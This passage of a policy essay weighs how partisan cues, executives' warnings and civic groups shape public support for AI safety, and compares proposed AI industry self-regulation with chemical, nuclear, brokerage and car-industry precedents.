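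The economist Alex Tabarrok argued that the events of September did not look like regulatory capture, because business loses power as the public pays more attention to an issue. The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued similarly in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that companies usually get their way on technical questions that voters ignore, where lobbyists know more than legislators. When voters start paying attention, politicians have more to lose by siding with business. In Grossmann (2026), *Can corporate scandals reinvigorate democracy?*, Culpepper and Taeku Lee argue that scandals can mobilise the public against business, as they did after the financial crisis. A company that wanted to write its own rules would therefore do better to avoid publicity than to warn the public that its industry might destroy the world.

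Tabarrok's argument is a reason to doubt a deliberate plot, but it does not rule out capture later. Legislators may pass a popular law while voters are paying attention, then leave an agency to define its tests after voters lose interest. Public attention also does not guarantee sensible rules. Leicht argues in *Seductive Salience* that AI policy becomes volatile once the public is stirred up, because simple stories about what AI is doing draw attention away from the policy's merits.

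Tyler Cowen, Tabarrok's co-blogger, agreed that the standard theory of capture did not fit. In *The correct model of AI CEO behavior* (2026), he suggested instead that Altman, Amodei and Musk each believe that the others cannot be trusted with very powerful AI and that the world would be best off if their own company won. If so, they can sincerely want to slow down and still be unwilling to let the others win. This resembles the enmity that raises the risk in the race model of Armstrong and colleagues.

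### Climate change as a precedent

Trump compared warnings about AI to warnings about climate change, which he also calls a hoax. Climate change is the best-studied case of a technical danger that became partisan in the United States. In the late 1990s, about half of Republicans and about half of Democrats told Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008, the share had risen to about three-quarters among Democrats and fallen to about four in ten among Republicans.

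In 2018, Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula analysed more than 8,000 newspaper and television stories about climate change to test the common explanation that fossil fuel companies and sceptical think tanks spread doubt through the media. These companies and think tanks received relatively little coverage. As the issue became more prominent, the stories mentioned politicians more often, and Democrats more often than Republicans. Democrats consistently called for action, while Republicans' messages were fewer and, until late in the period, ambiguous.

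In a second study, from 2021, Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into measures of climate scepticism, yearly from 1986 to 2014 and quarterly from 2001. They compared these with counts of different messages in the news. Party cues, especially from Democrats, were associated with changes in scepticism, including among Republicans. Republican voters may therefore have turned against the issue partly because they saw it as a Democratic cause, not only because their own leaders told them to.

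Time series alone cannot establish that Democratic speeches increased Republican scepticism, since an event such as a climate bill could have increased both. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment on party cues with 3,000 Americans recruited online, and it gave further evidence that such cues can change opinions.

If AI safety followed this pattern, enthusiastic support from Democrats could reduce Republican support even if Republican leaders said nothing. Several conditions for this existed in September 2026. According to Townhall, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to create a cabinet-level AI agency within days of a much-publicised resignation from Anthropic. The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026) reported that many Democratic politicians supported stronger rules.

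But the analogy fails in several ways. AI executives were among the loudest advocates of pacing, whereas oil executives did not lead the campaign for climate action. Climate scientists had agreed on the cause of warming, while AI researchers still disagree about the chance of catastrophe. Republican opposition also came early and plainly from the president himself, so it may have mattered more than any backlash against Democrats. But Republicans have been divided. Senator Josh Hawley, for example, proposed licensing advanced AI models with a Democratic colleague in September 2023. AI is also changing much faster than the climate, and another incident like the attack on Hugging Face could change opinion before party positions become fixed.

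### What leaders' framing costs and brings

Critics of every political persuasion published their suspicions of executives' warnings within days. Kinzinger, in *AI Could Be Dangerous*, took the danger seriously but noted that the people framing the debate also had the most money at stake. Nobody appears to have measured how much this suspicion reduces support for safety rules.

Research on climate change suggests, by analogy, that leaders' conduct affects their credibility. Attari, Krantz and Weber (2016) found that when Americans learned that a climate researcher used a lot of energy at home, they considered the researcher less credible and were less willing to follow the researcher's advice on saving energy. In a later study, researchers who had cut their energy use recovered much of their credibility. Karpf similarly complained that Amodei's worries had not led him to delay Anthropic's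 stock-market listing. Altman said he would postpone OpenAI's listing until at least 2027, partly because of safety, and this might help his credibility.

The best evidence on the harm from partisan sorting is an analogy with climate change, because polls on AI cannot show whether leaders' statements widened the gap between the parties.

Relying on a few leaders is risky because they may change their positions or quarrel. A campaign that relied on Altman's support for licensing in 2023 would have lost that support by 2025. If Cowen is right that Altman, Amodei and Musk distrust one another, a new quarrel could end their agreement about pacing even if the risk stayed the same.

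Leaders can also overlook the public's concerns. Amodei describes hostility to data centres as largely an outlet for wider economic worries, although polling had also linked it to the environment and local resources. The Indian Express lists jobs and children's education among voters' worries. But some voters share the leaders' fears. Barrett (2026), in *Making Sense of AI Dread?*, describes a New Jersey meeting with a member of Congress at which his neighbours asked about both data centres and machines that improve themselves and take over the world. Barrett nevertheless considers executives' apocalyptic warnings a misdirection.

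The clearest benefit of relying on leaders is speed. Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's essay on the day he published it, and 17 days later their companies signed an accord with President Trump, who had called the danger a hoax. This is direct evidence that a few people can get an issue onto the agenda quickly, although the accord was weak and Trump might have wanted one anyway. AI-related shares also fell around the world on the Monday after the essay, Financial Express reports, so investors evidently thought a slowdown was possible.

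It is less clear that expert credibility helps. In a study of climate messages in 27 countries, Većkalov and colleagues (2024) found that telling people about the scientific consensus slightly increased their belief in climate change and their worry about it, but not their support for public action. AI experts have no such consensus. People who hear Amodei's warning can also hear Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, call the risks overblown.

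### Unions, churches, professions and citizens' assemblies

Membership organisations might make support for AI safety less dependent on a few executives, but almost all the evidence about such organisations comes from their work on other issues.

Unions can change their members' views on policy. Kim and Margalit (2017) compared American union members with other workers and found that when a union reversed its position on trade, its members' opinions moved towards the new position. Differences in who joins unions explained at most a quarter of the gap in opinion between members and other workers. Union leaders are therefore another source of elite cues, though members can vote them out. Unions can also bargain over AI. American screenwriters won limits on studios' use of it after a 148-day strike in 2023, but those limits protected the writers' work and pay rather than protecting the public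 from a catastrophe.

Churches reach people who distrust both politicians and technology companies. Pope Leo XIV drew attention to AI in the first days of his papacy in 2025. But Pope Francis's 2015 letter on the environment is a discouraging precedent. Li and colleagues (2016) surveyed Americans before and after its publication and found that those who knew about the letter were more polarised on climate change than those who did not. Conservative Catholics who knew about it also tended to consider the Pope less credible on the subject. When a religious leader contradicts people's political views, they may keep those views and think less of the leader.

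Messengers who share an audience's politics can be more persuasive. Goldberg and colleagues (2021) tested a month-long online advertising campaign in two competitive congressional districts, using conservative speakers who included an evangelical climate scientist and a retired air force general. Republicans' understanding of climate change increased by several percentage points. This field experiment used real advertisements, which makes it stronger evidence than most studies of messengers, but it measured opinions soon after the campaign ended.

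The best evidence that professional bodies can influence the public comes from medicine. In 2021, a survey supported by the Czech Medical Chamber found that about 90% of doctors trusted the COVID-19 vaccines, while most people thought that only about half did. Bartoš and colleagues (2022) told a random half of about 2,100 people the true figure. The message cost almost nothing, yet vaccination in this group was about 4 percentage points higher, and the difference was still there nine months later. It worked by correcting a mistake about what doctors believed, so a body of AI researchers could copy it only on points where its members largely agree, such as the need for outside testing.

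Citizens' assemblies bring together people chosen by lot, who hear from experts and discuss an issue for days or months. In 2019, Fishkin and colleagues gathered more than 500 American voters for a long weekend and asked a separate control group the same questions. The participants' views moved closer together on the issues that had most divided the parties, and they came to dislike the other party less. This approach addresses partisan sorting directly, but only among participants.

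An assembly also needs a government that will act on its advice. In 2019 and 2020, 150 French citizens drew up 149 climate proposals, most of which President Macron had promised to pass on unchanged. His government then weakened or dropped many of them, and the citizens rated its response 3.3 out of 10. In 2024, Belgium convened 60 citizens to discuss AI, but no study appears to have tested whether their advice changed policy or persuaded anyone outside the assembly.

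## Safety cooperation among competitors in other industries

In March 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down, and the owners of other American nuclear plants realised that one company's accident could ruin them all. They set up a safety body, whose founding chairman concluded that "each licensee is a hostage of each other licensee" (quoted in Barnett and King, *Good Fences Make Good Neighbors*, 2008). Chemical companies, stockbrokers and car makers have also cooperated on standards, with very different results.

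| | Who could be excluded | Who checked | What happened to violators | Did one firm's failure hurt the rest? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemicals (Responsible Care) | Trade association members, who could still make chemicals if expelled | The companies themselves, then outside certifiers from 2005 | No expulsions in the first decade | Yes, especially after a major disaster |
| Nuclear power (INPO) | Any plant owner, at a risk to its insurance | Inspectors, including staff from other plants | Pressure from other executives, higher premiums, the regulator | Yes |
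| US brokers (FINRA) | Any firm, which then had to stop selling to the public | FINRA's examiners, under a government agency | Fines, suspension, expulsion | To some extent |
| European car makers | Outsiders to a private circle of rivals | The companies themselves | No known penalties within the group | No, the harm fell on people breathing the exhaust |

### Responsible Care

In December 1984, gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. During the 1980s, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%, and most people did not distinguish between companies. The industry's American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt.

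The programme contained more than 100 management practices for tasks such as preventing pollution and preparing for emergencies. Members had to keep reducing their waste, but they set their own targets and graded their own progress. The association could expel a member but had never done so when King and Lenox evaluated the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They note that antitrust rules often limit the penalties competitors can impose on each other.

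King and Lenox used the emissions reports that American factories must file with the government. Their data covered 3,606 factories and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of these companies belonged to the programme. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated what a factory of a given size would normally emit in each year and branch of the industry, and measured how far each factory was above or below that level.

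The companies that joined tended to be large, well known and dirtier than similar companies. After 1990, they improved more slowly than non-members. This difference was statistically significant in the simpler models, but not in models that compared each company with itself over time. Few companies joined or left after 1990, so the second kind of model had little data for comparing the same company as a member and as a non-member. The data therefore give no sign that membership helped and only weak evidence that it did harm.

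Members' improvement also sped up less than non-members' after the programme began. After 1990, members' yearly rate of improvement in total emissions rose by only 1 or 2 percentage points, compared with 11 or 12 for non-members. The gap is smaller in estimates for individual factories, where members' improvement sped up about half as much as non-members'. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted public pressure onto companies outside it.

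Later research tried harder to account for the kinds of companies that join. *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, 2013) estimated that membership raised a factory's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar factories outside the programme. An earlier version, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, found increases of 7% to 9% in air pollution relative to factory size, and only in some of its models, so it is uncertain how large the increase is.

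The strongest evidence for the programme is its effect on accidents. In *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013), Finger and Gamper-Rabindran estimated that membership prevented about 3 accidents a year per 100 factories, a fall of 69%. A different method gave an estimate of only 0.66 accidents. By either estimate, membership seems to have reduced accidents but not pollution, perhaps because an explosion destroys the owner's equipment and injures its staff, while most pollution harms other people.

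The programme also protected the industry's reputation. Barnett and King followed the share prices of 735 companies after 92 chemical accidents between 1980 and 2000. Before Bhopal, an average accident cost other companies in the same branch about 0.3% of their value. The loss rose to 1.1% after Bhopal and became negligible once Responsible Care began. Non-members gained as much from this protection as members, so they could free ride on it. The protection may also have weakened members' reasons to police one another, because a rival's accident no longer cost them much.

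In 2002, the association answered its critics by pointing to a new management system and an externally verified security programme, according to the Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). From 2005, every member needed outside certification. Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna compared 821 factories inside and outside the programme between 1996 and 2010 and found no detectable effect of certification on emissions (*Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs*, 2019). Li, Khanna and Vidovic also found no detectable effect on accidents at 1,136 factories (*The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents*, 2018).

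These results are evidence that auditors alone cannot rescue a weak agreement. A likely reason is that certifiers examined management systems, and a factory can have all the required procedures without reducing its emissions.

### Nuclear plant owners

Before Three Mile Island, many utility executives treated a nuclear plant like any other power station and cared only about its output, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry founded in 1979, made chief executives responsible for safety.

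INPO describes its methods in the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026). Every company licensed to build or run a commercial nuclear plant in the United States has always belonged to INPO, which now has 22 members. Its inspection teams include experienced staff from other companies. Each plant receives a written report and an overall numerical rating. The chief executives see each other's ratings at an annual meeting, so a bad rating is embarrassing even though it is never made public.

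The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) passes its reports to the nuclear industry's collective insurer, and a poor rating can raise a plant's premiums. Federal rules require owners to insure against damage to their own plants, so they can't go without cover. If a member ignores a serious problem, INPO's chief executive raises it with the member's chief executive and then, if necessary, its board. As a last resort, INPO can suspend the member.

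The Nuclear Regulatory Commission backs up INPO's oversight and can shut a plant down. INPO keeps its reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly, but if it learns that a member has broken federal rules, it makes sure the regulator hears of it. According to King and Lenox, by 2000 INPO had twice shown the regulator its assessment of a plant, and one of these cases ended in a shutdown.

Private pressure has sometimes failed. The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years before the regulator closed it in 1987, after learning that control-room operators slept on duty. INPO's complaints to the company's directors helped force out its top executives only after the closure.

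Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), judged INPO a surprising success, and the figures since then are consistent with that. Unplanned automatic shutdowns fell from about seven a year per reactor in 1980 to less than one by the late 1990s. INPO reported that radiation doses and industrial accident rates were near their lowest levels ever at the end of 2024. But it also reported a rise in emergency shutdowns in late 2023 and early 2024, and difficulty meeting its goal of halving serious equipment and operating failures from their 2021 level.

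It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. As Gamper-Rabindran and Finger point out, when nearly every company joins a scheme at once, researchers have no outsiders to compare with the members. The regulator also tightened its rules after 1979, and owners had a strong commercial reason to avoid shutdowns, since an idle reactor earns nothing. Hausman (2014) found that plants sold into competitive electricity markets became no less safe, and by some measures safer. This suggests that competition need not destroy such a scheme when safer operation is also more profitable.

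Neither INPO nor the regulator caught everything. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost through the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the cooling water. In a report published with a 2004 U.S. Senate hearing, Congress's auditors urged the regulator to deal with the plant's problems more aggressively. The Project On Government Oversight's *Who the Hell Is Regulating Who?* accuses the regulator of giving way to the industry throughout the 1980s. Even so, the regulator could close a plant, a threat that no chemical company faced from Responsible Care.

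INPO also does not lobby for nuclear power. In offshore drilling, by contrast, the American Petroleum Institute both wrote safety standards and lobbied against regulation. An industry representative told the national commission on the 2010 BP Deepwater Horizon oil spill that the institute's standards had sunk to the "lowest common denominator", which almost any company could meet. The government had adopted many of these standards as regulations. Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reports that the commission recommended an institute like INPO to supplement rather than replace government oversight.

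### American brokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) has much stronger legal powers than INPO. In 1938, Congress authorised brokers to regulate themselves, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. With few exceptions, a firm must belong to FINRA to sell securities to the American public. FINRA writes rules, inspects firms and punishes violations, while a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), approves the rules and hears appeals. In 2018, FINRA expelled 16 firms and barred 386 people from the industry.

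These powers have limits. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled in a case brought by the brokerage Alpine Securities that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The ruling was preliminary, but the court was plainly uneasy about a private body making the final decision on who may stay in business.

Other critics think FINRA is too lenient. Egan, Matvos and Seru (2019) examined the records of American financial advisers from 2005 to 2015 and found that about 7% had a history of misconduct. These advisers were five times as likely as the average adviser to commit new misconduct. About half lost their jobs after misconduct, but many of them soon found work at another firm in the industry. The records do not show whether a government regulator would have done better. The SEC missed Bernard Madoff's enormous fraud despite several warnings.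 FINRA missed it too, and said it had no authority over the part of his business where the fraud took place.

A 1990s scandal is more troubling for self-regulation because the offence benefited many members. Nasdaq dealers had kept the gap between their buying and selling prices artificially wide, at investors' expense. In 1996, the SEC censured FINRA's main predecessor for failing to police them. Brokers have some reason to restrain one another, since people in communities hit by Madoff's fraud later moved money away from other investment advisers too, but they have much less reason to stop a practice that enriches many of them.

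### Car makers and cleaner exhaust

In July 2021, the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for an agreement with Daimler about diesel exhaust. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had revealed the agreement.

The three companies had developed systems that inject a urea solution called AdBlue into the exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides, which damage the lungs. More AdBlue can clean the exhaust better, but the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills. At technical meetings between 2009 and 2014, the companies agreed on tank sizes and on how far a car should go between refills. They also assured one another that none would clean its exhaust much better than the law required, although they had the technology to do so.

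Suppose two car makers each earn 10 if both only meet the legal minimum on emissions. If only one sells a cleaner car, it earns 12 and its rival earns 6. If both do, each earns 8. Each company earns more by selling a cleaner car whatever the other does, so both end up with 8 and the public gets cleaner air. This is a prisoner's dilemma for the companies, and they can escape it by agreeing to stay at the minimum, but then the public, which has no say in the agreement, loses the cleaner air.

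The Commission treated the agreement itself as illegal, so it did not have to estimate how much cleaner the cars would have been without it. But it accepted some of the companies' cooperation, including a standard filler neck for AdBlue tanks and joint work on dosing software.

American car makers faced a similar accusation decades earlier. In 1955, they agreed to share patents on pollution controls, which looks like a contribution to a public good. In 1969, the US government sued them, alleging that they had used their cooperation to delay introducing the controls. They settled without admitting guilt.

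### What AI developers share with these industries

Self-regulation schemes that worked are easier to find than those that quietly dissolved. Suppose 20 industries tried to regulate themselves and 4 succeeded. If researchers wrote about all 4 successes but only 2 of the 16 failures, two-thirds of the published cases would be successes, although only a fifth of the schemes worked. The record of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) therefore shows that self-regulation can work, but not how often it does.

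Frontier developers resemble nuclear plant owners in that there are few of them, their chief executives know one another, and a disaster at one could lead to public anger and new laws that affect them all. But American plant owners all answered to one regulator that could close their plants, while frontier developers work in several countries and mostly need no licence. Developers also compete more directly, because one that delays a model may lose customers to a rival within weeks. And plant owners lose money as soon as a reactor shuts down unexpectedly, whereas a model with a dangerous flaw may sell well until someone exploits it.

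AI companies have planned a Standards Authority modelled on FINRA, but without the law that makes FINRA hard to leave. Congress could change this by requiring companies to join before they sell the most powerful models. Government supervision has also protected much of FINRA's work from antitrust claims, and a purely private authority would lack that protection. Even with a similar law, FINRA's record with brokers suggests that an authority would be better at punishing one careless member than at challenging a risky practice that all its members profit from.

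AI safety cooperation today probably most resembles the early years of Responsible Care, when the public distrusted the industry, promises were broad, companies chose their own targets and none were expelled. Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, notes that such codes appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy, and that companies can enjoy many of an association's benefits without joining. Lenox (2004) warns in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* that poor performers may join for cover or make little effort once they are members.

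Andrew King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) finds that effective programmes have outside pressure to discipline members, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. AI developers already have forums, but their checks are weaker in one respect than even the chemical industry's. The law required factories to report their emissions, while the scores for AI companies' White House promises are based on what the companies chose to publish. Without comparable figures, nobody could repeat King and Lenox's study for AI.

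Developers could also collude as the car makers did, because they hold the same kind of technical meetings and outsiders would struggle to tell whether a common test could have been more demanding. Unlike the car makers, several developers advertise their safety, which gives each of them a reason to exceed the common standard. An agreement that sets a minimum leaves that reason in place, but if it also discourages members from doing more, perhaps because a stricter test would embarrass the others, it would repeat the car makers' offence.
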